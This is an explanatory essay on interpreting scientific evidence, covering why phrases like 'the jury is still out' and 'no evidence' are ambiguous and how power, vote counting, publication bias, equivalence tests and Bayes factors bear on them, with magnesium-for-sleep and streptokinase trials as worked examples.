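# Why "the jury is still out" is an unreliable signal: tiny effects, weak studies and uneven standards of evidence

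## What can "the jury is still out" mean?

"The jury is still out" is a stock phrase for a question that the evidence has not yet settled. Journalists, doctors and officials use it about subjects such as diets, drugs and teaching methods, as they do similar phrases like "the evidence is mixed" and "more research is needed". A health story might say that many people swear by magnesium for sleep, but the jury is still out. Similarly, Cleveland Clinic's *Does Magnesium Help You Sleep Better?* (2026) says below its headline, "There's limited research on whether the supplement can help you snooze", and *In the News* from NCCIH, the US government's centre for complementary medicine, reported "very little research" on the subject.

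A reader of such a sentence will probably picture an open question with researchers busy on it. That is one possibility among several:

- Few studies exist. Nobody has looked hard, and the answer could be almost anything that common sense allows.
- Many small studies exist of an effect that is real. Each is too small to detect the effect reliably, so some come out positive and others do not, and the pile looks like a disagreement.
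- Many studies exist of an effect that is absent, and flaws in how researchers ran or reported them have produced enough positive results to keep the idea alive.
- The effect varies between groups of people, so that studies of different groups get different answers and all of them are correct.
- The question is closed, perhaps with the answer "no effect worth having", and someone disputes it, whether from conviction or because an open question suits them.

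Magnesium could fit most of these descriptions. *Using magnesium supplements for sleep is all the rage* (Rogers) cites a sleep specialist who says that few studies exist. According to *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep* (Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues, 2025), five earlier trials with only 247 participants in total split two against three on whether magnesium helped. Small trials could split this way whether or not magnesium has an effect. *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults* (Mah and Pitre, 2021) describes a trial that reported an effect on only one of a sleep questionnaire's seven sub-scores, using an arbitrary cut-off, which can easily produce a positive result when there is no effect. In Schuster and colleagues' own trial, people who ate little magnesium seemed to benefit more from the supplement, but the only measure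 of diet was a single unvalidated question.

It matters which description is true, because combining many small studies helps a great deal if their only problem is size. If they share a bias, the combined result is more precise but still wrong.

### The phrase as a signal

A phrase is a signal that a question is open only if people use it more often of open questions than of closed ones. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio: the probability of hearing the phrase if the question is open, divided by the probability of hearing it if the question is closed. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on a listener's beliefs:

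odds of "open" after hearing the phrase = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 30 of 100 health questions are open and 70 are closed, and that commentators say "the jury is still out" about 90% of each kind. They will say it about 27 open questions and 63 closed ones, so a question described this way has a 27 in 90, or 30%, chance of being open. That is the same as its chance before anyone used the phrase, because the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1. The phrase is therefore useless for telling open questions from closed ones, even though commentators use it for nearly every open question.

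The phrase's reliability depends mainly on how rarely commentators use it for closed questions. If they used it for 27 of 30 open questions but only 21 of 70 closed ones, it would be three times as likely to be used for an open question as for a closed one, and hearing it would raise the chance that a question is open from 30% to about 56%.

The ratio also depends as much on the speaker as on the phrase. When a specialist who readily calls questions settled declines to do so, that is informative. A trade association that expresses doubt mainly when the findings go against its members may have a ratio below 1, in which case its doubts are a reason to think the question is settled. Calls for more research are so routine in medical reviews that they are a poor guide to what the reviews found.

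Even a high ratio would show only whether the question is open. We could not use it to tell an effect that nobody has studied from one that differs between groups.

### The basic terms, in one small trial

Telling these situations apart takes a few statistical terms, and the trial by Schuster and colleagues illustrates nearly all of them. They recruited adults across Germany who reported sleeping badly and randomly assigned 155 of them to take either 250 milligrams of magnesium a day or a placebo for four weeks. The analysis covered 153. The main outcome was the Insomnia Severity Index, a seven-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 28, with higher scores meaning worse insomnia. Both groups averaged about 15.5 at the start. After four weeks, the placebo group averaged 12.8 and the magnesium group 11.0.

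The effect size is how large a difference is, as opposed to how sure anyone is that it is not zero. Here the raw difference at the end was 1.8 points. After adjusting for starting scores, age, sex and a few other things, Schuster and colleagues put it at 1.6. (The placebo group improved too, by 2.3 points on the adjusted figures against 3.9 for magnesium, so more than half of what a magnesium taker experienced would probably have happened anyway.)

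Points on an insomnia questionnaire mean little to someone used to another scale, so researchers often divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread. The result is the standardised difference, or d. Here the final scores differed by 1.8 points and the standard deviation was about 5, so d is roughly 0.36. Schuster and colleagues report 0.20, which comes from their adjusted model. The effect is modest on either figure, but because the two differ, it is worth checking how a published d was calculated. With a d of 0.36 and bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen magnesium taker would be sleeping better than a randomly chosen placebo taker about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

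A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. It is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at a stated error rate, usually 5%. For the adjusted difference of 1.6 points, it ran from 0.0 to 3.3, so the data are compatible with practically no benefit and also with one twice as large as the estimate. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if magnesium did nothing, was 0.049, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold for "statistically significant". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of experiments, reports that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with bare verdicts of significance, though many still overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value.

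Power is the probability that a study yields a statistically significant result if the effect has a stated size. Schuster and colleagues planned for a d of 0.45 and calculated that 62 people per group would give them 80% power. If the true d is 0.20, a trial with about 76 people per group has only about 24% power, so on average about three in four such trials would miss the effect. Reaching 80% power would take nearly 400 people per group.

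A result that is not statistically significant is a null result. This trial produced ten, one for each secondary comparison, and they differ in how large a benefit remains plausible. On a single 0-to-10 question about sleep quality, the magnesium group did 0.7 points better, with an interval from 0.1 points worse to 1.4 points better. The top of that range is about two thirds of a standard deviation, which would be a substantial benefit. On perceived stress, the difference was 0.4 points in magnesium's favour, and the top of the interval was 2.5 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Neither result shows that the effect is absent, but a large effect is much less plausible for stress than for sleep quality. Showing absence takes an equivalence test, which checks whether the data reject every effect large enough to matter. The same four-week trial could be reported as "Magnesium eases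 insomnia" or "No evidence magnesium improves sleep quality".

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies, weighting them mainly by their precision. Mah and Pitre found three trials of magnesium in older adults, with 151 people in all, and could pool two of them, with 55 people, to estimate the effect on the time taken to fall asleep. People who took magnesium fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner, with a confidence interval of 7 to 27 minutes. They also slept 16 minutes longer, with an interval from 6 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The first result is clearly statistically significant, but Mah and Pitre still rated the certainty of the evidence as low because the samples were tiny and the trial reports lacked details of how participants were randomised or blinded.

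### "There is no evidence"

The phrase "no evidence" has the same problem as "the jury is still out", in a worse form. In *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is a Red Flag for Bad Science Communication* (December 2021), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that science writers use "no evidence" both for plausible and very likely true claims that nobody has checked, and for claims that good evidence shows to be false. Van Horn (2021) quotes the essay at length in *The Trouble With 'No Evidence'*.

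His examples come from the Covid pandemic. Newspapers reported no evidence that the virus passed between humans, then no evidence linking it to indoor dining, then no hard evidence that a new strain spread faster. Within about a month of each report, the unsupported claim turned out to be true. The same readers then saw a headline that there was "no evidence that 45,000 people died of vaccine-related complications". Here the phrase meant that the claim was false, but a reader who remembered the earlier reports would have learned to expect that a claim with "no evidence" would soon be confirmed.

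The day after Alexander's essay, the Financial Times reported no evidence that the Omicron variant was milder than its predecessor, Delta. Alexander's follow-up, *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, explains that the report was based on one study that had failed to reject the hypothesis of no difference. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the estimated chance that Omicron was less lethal fell from 72% to 63% and later rose to 80%. The initial fall took the odds from about 2.6 to 1 down to 1.7 to 1, a likelihood ratio of roughly two thirds. The forecasters treated the study as weak evidence against the claim, which is very different from there being no evidence for it.

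How much a null result should change anyone's mind depends on the trial's statistical power. If an effect is absent, a test at the 5% level gives a null result 95% of the time. If the effect is real with a d of 0.20, a trial the size of the magnesium trial gives a null result about 76% of the time. A null result from such a trial is therefore about 0.8 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is absent, which should hardly change anyone's mind. A trial with 95% power would give a null result only 5% of the time if the effect were real, so a null result would be 19 times as likely if the effect were absent. "Studied and not found" can therefore be almost as uninformative as "not studied", or it can come close to refuting the effect.

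Doctors had met the problem earlier. In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, a short piece in the medical journal JAMA, the New York University physician R. Scott Braithwaite (2013) warned about the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" (EBM stands for evidence-based medicine). He pointed out that there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces pedestrian deaths, because nobody has run a trial. He counted 3,055 appearances of the phrase in MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers, and called it "ambiguous while seeming precise".

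Braithwaite finds three meanings where Alexander finds two, and he ties them to the letter grades that the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, gives to preventive care. The phrase may mean that research has proved a treatment to have no benefit (grade D), that the evidence is inconclusive or insufficient (grade I), or that the decision is a close call because risks exceed benefits for some patients but not for others (grade C). If someone hears D when the speaker meant I, a patient may go without a treatment that might have helped. Braithwaite recommends saying which meaning is intended and, where the evidence is inconclusive, adding whether experience or other knowledge favors one choice.

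*Law of No Evidence*, a reply to Alexander's essay, argues that the phrase "no evidence" is a deliberate manipulation: the speaker implies that a claim is false and, if challenged, retreats to the weaker position that no proper trial has proved it. Some speakers surely do this, but several commenters on the reply thought that most were just confused, and at least one anecdote supports them. *"No Evidence" as a Valley of Bad Rationality* retells the story of a doctor who said there was no evidence that more chemotherapy would help a patient who was already doing well. A relative asked whether that meant many studies had shown no benefit or there were too few studies to tell, and the doctor did not understand the difference.

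### Three questions in one phrase

"The jury is still out" is confusing partly because it sounds like an answer to three separate questions: what to believe, what to do, and what to study next. In a courtroom these questions are linked, since nobody sentences the defendant until the jury comes back, but elsewhere the answer to one may not settle the others.

Mah and Pitre call the research on magnesium too poor for doctors to make well-informed recommendations, but add that the trials may support taking it because it is cheap and widely available. These remarks are consistent if the first is about belief and the second about action. A dietitian whom Rogers interviewed reasons in the same way, describing magnesium as "pretty easy to recommend, even though the research might not be robust". A healthy adult who takes it without benefit has wasted a few capsules. Someone whose kidneys cannot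 clear magnesium properly could end up with a dangerous level in their blood, so for them the same evidence about sleep is a reason not to take it. Braithwaite argues more generally that holding back for lack of evidence makes sense when a treatment is risky or expensive, and much less sense when it is neither.

What to study next is a separate question. Schuster and colleagues would like longer trials that record sleep with instruments and measure magnesium levels in the laboratory. A trial with good power to detect a d of 0.20 would need nearly 800 people. Whether it would be worth the money depends on who would act differently because of the result. Even if the effect is very uncertain, the trial wouldn't help someone who plans to keep taking a cheap capsule whatever it finds.

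## Why do studies disagree when the true answer is fixed?

Studies of the same question can disagree just because each one measures different people. Schmidt (1996), in *Statistical Significance Testing and Cumulative Knowledge in Psychology*, uses real data on 1,428 people whose scores on a clerical test correlated 0.22 with their job performance. Dividing the data at random into 21 studies of 68 people produced correlations from 0.02 to 0.39, eight of them statistically significant. The results differed only because of who happened to be in each study, but someone who read the studies as separate reports might conclude that the test works in some workplaces and not in others, with a correlation of about 0.33 where it works.

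Chance can make a real effect look doubtful, but it is much less likely to make an absent effect look promising. If a treatment does nothing, only about one trial in 40 will show a statistically significant benefit. When a larger share of the trials of a useless treatment do, the usual reason is that favourable results reach readers more easily than others, or that researchers gave themselves several chances to get one. Either can make research on a useless treatment look just like research on one that works.

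### Two literatures with the same score

Suppose a treatment has a small effect, with a d of 0.2, and researchers test it in trials with 64 people per group, a common size because it gives 80% power to detect a d of 0.5. Journals publish every trial, whatever the result. Call these published trials Literature A.

The standard error of d, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is about √(1/64 + 1/64) = 0.18 in such a trial. A result has to be about twice that, or 0.35, to be significant. A trial that measured the effect exactly right, at 0.2, would therefore give a null result. Only trials that overestimate the effect by at least three quarters reach significance, and about 20% do, or four in every 20.

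Now suppose that another treatment does nothing, and that researchers test it in trials of the same size. Call this Literature B. Of every 1,000 trials, about 25 significantly favour the treatment by chance. Journals publish all 25, but only one in ten of the other 975, or about 98. So 25 of the 123 published trials, or about 20%, significantly favour the treatment. Someone who looks up 20 published trials will again find about four successes. Researchers will have run about 163 trials to produce those 20, and the other 143 will be unpublished.

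The traditional way to review such a literature is vote counting. *Multivariate Meta-Analysis* (Becker, 2007) describes the method: the reviewer counts the studies with significant results for a hypothesis, significant results against it and neither, then accepts the result of the largest group. In each of the two literatures here, about four studies are in favour and 16 are null. A strict reviewer would conclude that neither treatment works, which is wrong about A. A more cautious reviewer would say that the evidence is mixed and the jury is still out, which doesn't tell readers whether either treatment works.

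Looking more closely at the significant trials does not help much. Their average d is 0.45 in A and 0.41 in B. These averages are close because a trial's d has to exceed 0.35 to be significant, whatever the true effect is.

If we knew that journals had published every trial, the count would be informative, because four successes in 20 would be about 170 times as likely for a treatment with a d of 0.2 as for a useless one. But if most of a useless treatment's null results go unpublished, as in Literature B, it is just as likely to show four successes in 20 as Literature A's treatment is with every trial published. Selective publication also inflates estimates of real effects. If journals had filtered Literature A as they filtered B, nearly three quarters of its published trials would be significant, and their average effect would be 0.36 instead of 0.2.

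Researchers themselves find such counts hard to interpret. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, asked psychologists to imagine a theory that they thought had a 50% chance of being right, and four new experiments, each with 50% power. If two of the four are significant, Bayes' rule puts the theory's chance at:

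(0.5² × 0.5²) / (0.5² × 0.5² + 0.05² × 0.95²) ≈ 96.5%

Among the 1,334 participants in 2022, the average answer was 47%. Only about 2% answered in line with Bayes' rule, and many seem to have used the share of significant results, or averaged it with the 50% they started from. Some of their pessimism may be reasonable, since the formula assumes that nobody has hidden or manipulated any results. Participants who suspected that the experimenters had pushed their results towards significance gave lower answers. But telling participants that the experimenters had registered their plans in advance made no detectable difference.

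### What tells the two apart

Averaging the sizes of all published results is more useful than sorting them into successes and failures. With 20 trials in each, the average d is about 0.20 in A and 0.08 in B. B's average is above zero because a fifth of its published trials average 0.41, even though the rest average slightly below zero.

Most of the useful information is in the 16 trials that vote counting treats as failures. These average about 0.14 in A and −0.01 in B. Even counting the trials that favour the treatment, significantly or not, would help, since about 17 of 20 do in A and 12 of 20 in B. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's medical reviews, accepts this kind of count when the trial reports give too little detail for anything better. It calls counts of significant results "unacceptable"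 and warns that reviewers often make them without noticing, by writing things like "3 of 10 studies showed improvement".

The average is not a perfect test either. By chance, the average of 20 trials could fall anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.28 in A, and from about −0.02 to 0.18 in B, so an average of 0.15 could come from either. A meta-analysis that took B's published trials at face value would also find a statistically significant benefit about half the time.

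### Why more studies can make the verdict worse

In 1980 the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed that vote counting can get worse as studies accumulate. Becker summarized their result as "more evidence can lead to poorer decisions".

As the number of studies grows, the share that are significant approaches the power of a single study, just as the share of heads approaches one half when someone keeps tossing a coin. If power is 20%, the share approaches 20%. A reviewer who requires a majority of significant results might see one by luck among a few studies, but this becomes practically impossible among many. Song and Tseng (2014), in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*, show more generally that whenever power is below the share the reviewer requires, the chance of detecting a real effect falls towards zero as studies are added.

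For Literature A, where the treatment works, the figures are:

| Number of trials | Chance that most are significant | Chance that the pooled result is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 6% | 72% |
| 11 | 1% | 96% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Both methods use the same trials, but pooling them reduces the standard error, while the vote discards nearly everything each trial measured. Lowering the threshold for the vote wouldn't solve the problem, because if 10% of trials were enough, A would pass, but so would B.

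Low power is common, at least in psychology. Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos (2017), in *What Meta-Analyses Reveal about the Replicability of Psychological Research*, examined 200 areas of research and found that typical power was about 36% and that only about 8% of studies reached the conventional 80%. If journals published everything, most studies in an area with 36% power would miss a real effect, so a majority vote would eventually reject it.

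Vote counting can also err in the other direction. *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example in which two small studies, with 50 people in total, report large effects, and then a study of 550 people finds an effect close to zero. Counting votes gives a two-to-one majority for an effect that probably doesn't exist.

Reviewers may also try to explain a split vote. Schmidt imagines many experiments, each with 15 rats per group, on a drug that improves learning by half a standard deviation. About 37% of the experiments would find a significant effect, averaging 0.89 standard deviations. A reviewer might conclude that the drug has a large effect in some experiments and none in others, and call for research on whether the strain of rat or the method of injection makes the difference. Neither would explain the split, because the drug's true effect was the same in every experiment.

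Something similar seems to have happened in research on memory. Between 1948 and 1969, psychologists published about 40 studies on spontaneous recovery, the return of a learned association after it has been extinguished. About half of the studies found a statistically significant effect, and most textbooks concluded that the effect was ephemeral. *Why Perform a Meta-Analysis* (Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues, 2009) describes a later reanalysis by Joseph Rossi, who found an average d of 0.39. If that was the true effect, the studies had slightly under 50% power on average, so about half of them should have been significant. Rossi concluded that the issue had been abandoned more than resolved.

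### Streptokinase: a real effect that looked mixed

The best-known medical example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Between 1959 and 1988, 33 randomised trials tested whether injecting it after a heart attack saves lives. Only six (18%) were statistically significant on their own, about the same share as in Literature A. Borenstein and colleagues report that this led people to see the results as conflicting.

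Most of the trials were far too small, with a median of slightly over 100 patients. If about 19% of untreated patients die and the drug prevents a fifth of those deaths, a trial with 50 patients per group would have, on average, nine or ten deaths without the drug and seven or eight with it. Chance typically moves the difference by about four deaths, so a benefit of two is very hard to detect, and the trial's power is only about 8%. Many of the null trials had larger observed benefits than the significant ones, but too few patients for those benefits to reach statistical significance.

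Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, added the trials one at a time in order of date and recalculated the pooled result after each, to find when the answer could have been known. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the odds of death were 26% lower with streptokinase, with a confidence interval from 8% to 41% lower. The next 25 trials enrolled another 34,542 patients and did little except narrow the interval. They included GISSI, an Italian trial with 11,712 patients that reported in 1986, and ISIS-2, a trial with 17,187 patients that reported in 1988. Across all 33 trials, Borenstein and colleagues estimated a 21% reduction in the risk of death, with an interval from 13% to 28%.

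*Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) notes that the pooled result was highly significant by 1977, but that treatments of this kind were not widely recommended until ten years later. This delay does not necessarily mean that doctors ignored a settled answer.

Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, dispute the date. Their statistical objection is that Lau and colleagues tested the data again after every trial, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. When there is no effect, testing a growing body of data ten times at equal intervals, at the 5% level, will produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. Boesen and Gluud used a stricter threshold that allows for repeated testing and for differences between trials. The pooled result did not cross it until 1985, after GISSI had begun.

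Boesen and Gluud also doubt that the early trials should have been pooled. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo, some with no treatment and others with heparin, an active drug. Many were unblinded or had uncertain randomisation. When Boesen and Gluud kept only the trials that used a placebo or no treatment, the pooled result had barely reached conventional significance by the end of GISSI. They conclude that the two large trials were justified.

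Both sides accept that the drug works, so the dispute is about when the evidence became sufficient. Boesen and Gluud seem right that 1973 is too early. A reader then had a handful of mostly null trials and a significant average, and Literature B produces the same pattern about half the time. ISIS-2 was convincing because it didn't depend on the earlier trials. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reports that 9.2% of the patients allocated streptokinase died of vascular causes within five weeks, and that the odds of such a death were about a quarter lower with streptokinase alone than with a placebo.

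### How an absent effect acquires positive studies

The successes in Literature B are due to publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish wanted or significant results more often than others. This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher with a null result from a small trial may reasonably think it is weak evidence and write up something else first. A reviewer may recommend rejection for the same reason. A company may have less reasonable motives for not publishing a disappointing trial. Each of the 143 trials missing from Literature B might have been almost worthless alone, but together they would have made it obvious that the treatment does nothing.

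Flexible analysis can also distort the evidence, even when every trial is published. Researchers have to decide which outcome to emphasise, whom to exclude, which subgroups to examine and when to stop collecting data. If they make these decisions after seeing the results, they can try different choices until something is statistically significant. Psychologists call this p-hacking. Researchers may do it while believing they are just looking for the most sensible analysis.

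Suppose a treatment does nothing, journals publish every trial, and each team measures nine unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one outcome is significantly favourable is 1 − 0.975⁹, or about 20%, so one trial in five can again report a success. Real outcomes usually overlap, which reduces the number of separate chances. The magnesium trial that reported a benefit on one of seven sleep sub-scores similarly had several chances to find a benefit by luck.

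Flexible analysis can also make the plain average misleading. If each team reports whichever of its nine outcomes looks best, the average published d will be about 0.26, which is higher than in Literature A, where the treatment works. If teams instead report their planned outcome and switch only when another is significant, the average will be about 0.08, as in Literature B. Statistical corrections for publication bias exist, but they depend on assumptions about how the results were selected. Sceptics suspect that both kinds of selection explain the positive trials of homeopathy.

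Reviewers can introduce the same problem when they choose results from papers. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticise a review of whether people perform better when they have more "situation awareness" (roughly, knowing what is going on around them). The reviewers gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was significant, even if nine others weren't. A typical paper reported three correlations, each with about 41% power, so it had about an 80% chance of full marks if the three were independent. The reviewers also averaged only the significant or nearly significant correlations and got 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues got 0.29 using all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers. The association may well be real, but the selection exaggerated it by more than half.

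A large registered trial avoids most of these problems. Before collecting any data, the researchers publicly state the main outcome, how many people they will recruit and how they will analyse the results. If they then break the plan or fail to publish, others can see it. With 1,000 people per group, the confidence interval would extend about 0.09 either side of the estimate. The trial would give a significant result over 99% of the time for the treatment in Literature A, and a significant favourable result only 2.5% of the time for the treatment in B. It would need 2,000 people, compared with 2,560 in the 20 small trials of A and about 21,000 in all the trials of B, published and unpublished.

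## Can research show that an effect is absent?

No study can show that an effect is exactly zero. Even if a treatment does nothing, the confidence interval around its estimated effect contains small effects as well as zero. But a large enough study can show that an effect is smaller than some stated size, which is enough for most purposes. Martin Burton writes on Cochrane UK's blog that when a large body of evidence leaves room only for a trivially small effect, reviewers can say that a treatment "does not work" and that further studies are unnecessary.

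Many claims of "no effect" have much weaker support. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to the medical habit of calling a trial "negative" when its result is not statistically significant. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they were looking for was real, they had a 5% chance of a significant result, no better than the chance of a false alarm if the treatments were identical. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

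Altman and Bland also worried about harms. They asked whether the lack of clear evidence that BSE ("mad cow disease") could pass from cows to people meant that the risk was negligible. Seven months later, the British government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in people.

The mistake is still common in psychology. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a null result. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles treat the null result as showing no effect. That range includes mild wording such as "the groups were similar". If only explicit claims about people in general are counted, the estimate is between 54% and 62%. None of the 599 articles stated the smallest effect that would have mattered.

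Repeating a null result does not necessarily show that an effect is absent. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated experiments from published cancer papers, included 15 effects that the original researchers had interpreted as null. One of its criteria for a successful replication was that neither the original result nor the new one was statistically significant, and 11 of the 15 met it. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of null results*, point out that a team can nearly always meet this criterion by running a very small replication. In one of the 11 successes, the original and the replication each had a sample of three.

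Pawel and colleagues checked instead whether both studies in each pair ruled out every effect of 0.74 standard deviations or more, a generous limit. Only four pairs passed. The other 11 were inconclusive, and they were the same 11 that the project had counted as successes. The four that passed had failed the project's criterion because at least one of the two results was statistically significant. Three of them came from a single paper and its replication, whose samples of 514 and 1,153 were large enough both to detect an effect and to show that it was below the limit.

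Requiring each study to pass separately is strict, and combining the two studies in each pair might have settled a few more pairs. But to get 11 successes with their test, Pawel and colleagues would have had to treat effects of more than two standard deviations as negligible.

### How to rule an effect out

The test that Pawel and colleagues used is the standard equivalence test, known as "two one-sided tests". *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online textbook by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, illustrates it with researchers who tire people out by making them carry heavy boxes. The researchers want to show that this does not also change people's mood. The procedure is:

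1. Choose the smallest difference that matters, ideally before collecting data. Here it is half a point on the mood scale, in either direction.
2. Test whether the data reject a true difference of −0.5 or lower.
3. Test whether the data reject a true difference of +0.5 or higher.
4. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, conclude that the true difference lies between −0.5 and +0.5.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits between the two limits. (It is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.)

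With 15 people per group, the box-carriers' mood averages 0.32 points lower than the other group's, with a p-value of 0.42. The result is inconclusive because the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, which rules out an improvement of half a point but not a worsening of half a point. The researchers therefore can't conclude that mood did not differ.

If the researchers had found the same averages with 200 people per group, the interval would have run from −0.498 to −0.142. This just fits between the limits, so carrying boxes does not change mood by as much as half a point. The interval also excludes zero, so carrying boxes does lower mood a little. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the four possible combinations:

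| | Data reject every effect that matters | Data do not reject every effect that matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Data reject zero** | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| **Data do not reject zero** | Any effect is too small to matter | Inconclusive |

A conventional significance test gives only the row, so a result that is "not significant" could belong in either cell of the bottom one.

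### How many people it takes

The sample size for an equivalence test follows from two requirements. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.64 standard errors either side of the estimate, and all of it has to fit within the limits. The estimate will also miss the true value by chance. If the true effect is zero, the estimate will fall within 1.28 standard errors of it 80% of the time. For 80% power, the limit therefore has to be about 1.64 + 1.28, or 2.93, standard errors from zero (after rounding). With n people in each group, the standard error of d is about √(2/n), so:

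n = 2 × 2.93² / (limit)² ≈ 17.1 / (limit)²

| Smallest effect that matters (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 1,700 |
| 0.05 | 6,900 |
| 0.01 | 171,000 |

Halving the smallest effect to be ruled out quadruples the number of people required. A trial with about 76 people per group, like the magnesium trial, has 80% power to rule out only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or larger.

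These figures assume that the true effect is exactly zero. If the true effect is just below the limit, researchers need many more people to show that it doesn't reach the limit. With a true d of 0.04 and a limit of 0.05, they would need about 124,000 people per group instead of 6,900. If the true effect is exactly at the limit, no sample size is enough.

Because of this arithmetic, anyone who wants to keep a question open can always propose a smaller effect than the existing studies can rule out. Suppose a trial with 1,700 people per group rules out effects of 0.1 or more. A defender of the treatment can reply that an effect of 0.05 is still possible. A trial four times as large could rule that out, but the defender could then move to 0.01, and ruling out 0.001 would require 17 million people per group. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted wording like "studies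 have not ruled it out" about vaccines and autism. Such a statement is true of any effect if the effect is allowed to be small enough, so it is informative only if it gives a size.

### Evidence for exactly zero

Some theories predict that an effect is exactly zero. An equivalence test cannot support that prediction over a very small effect, but a Bayes factor can. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, in this case "there is no effect" and "there is an effect". However, the second hypothesis makes no definite prediction until researchers specify how large the effect is likely to be.

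Suppose a trial with 800 people per group gives an estimate of exactly 0, with a standard error of 0.05. If there is no effect, estimates from such trials will form a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under the rival hypothesis, suppose the true effect is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, so effects of around 0.3 in either direction would be unsurprising. Estimates would then vary with both the true effect and chance in the trial, giving a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.05²), or about 0.304.

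The height of a bell curve at its centre is inversely proportional to its standard deviation, so an estimate of 0 is about 6 times (0.304 / 0.05) as likely if there is no effect as it is under the rival hypothesis.

If the rival hypothesis instead predicts effects of around 0.1, the same calculation gives √(0.1² + 0.05²) / 0.05, or only about 2. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses were equally likely would now put the chance of no effect at 86% in the first case and 69% in the second.

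The answers differ because the rival hypotheses predict different results. If effects are usually around 0.3, an estimate of exactly 0 is surprising. If they are usually around 0.1, an estimate near zero is quite likely, so it is only weak evidence against that hypothesis. If they are usually around 0.02, this result is almost as likely as it would be with no effect, and the Bayes factor would be 1.08.

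The evidence for "no effect" therefore looks strong against a rival hypothesis that predicts implausibly large effects and weak against one that predicts tiny effects, so sceptics and believers can each choose a rival that favours their view. Pawel and colleagues recommend that people who know the subject choose the rival before collecting data, and then show how the result changes with other choices. In the cancer replications, when the rival allowed for anything from small to large effects, both studies favoured "no effect" by more than 3 to 1 in only one of the 15 pairs.

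The two methods can also appear to contradict each other. For the three effects from the paper with the large samples, the equivalence test showed effects below the limit, while the Bayes factors from the replication were overwhelmingly against an effect of exactly zero. Both results can be right, because an effect can be below the limit without being zero. Which result matters depends on its use. A physicist testing a conservation law may care whether an effect is exactly zero, but a doctor choosing a treatment almost never does.

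### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

The best way to set the limit is to work out how large the effect must be to do what the theory claims. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes research on whether women's faces become redder at the fertile stage of their cycle, as a signal to men. In a study of 22 women, redness did increase, but by too little for men to see. The increase therefore couldn't work as a signal, and the result counted against the theory even though the effect was real.

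If a treatment is meant to make people feel better, researchers can ask people how large a change they notice. In one study, people filled in a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart, and said whether their mood had changed. Among those who reported "a little" change, scores had shifted by an average of just under 0.3 points on a five-point scale. A treatment that shifts scores by much less than this probably makes no difference that people would notice.

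Costs can also set the limit. One analysis looked at training to improve the mental abilities of drivers over 75, which cost $247.50 per person. The chance of an accident was 7.1%, and an accident cost $22,000. On these figures alone, the training would pay for itself if it prevented about 16% of accidents. The published analysis, which also compared training everyone with training only those selected by a screening test, used a 25% reduction as its threshold.

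The limit therefore depends on the decision. A d of 0.1 might not justify months of weekly therapy, but it could justify taking a safe capsule that costs a few pence.

Researchers often lack this kind of information and fall back on conventions. The most common is to treat a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but typical effect sizes vary between fields. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites a proposal that a correlation of 0.29 is relatively large in research on individual differences, while another proposal puts the threshold for "large" in social psychology at 0.41. Even a benchmark that suits its field shows only how an effect compares with other published effects, not whether it is large enough to matter.

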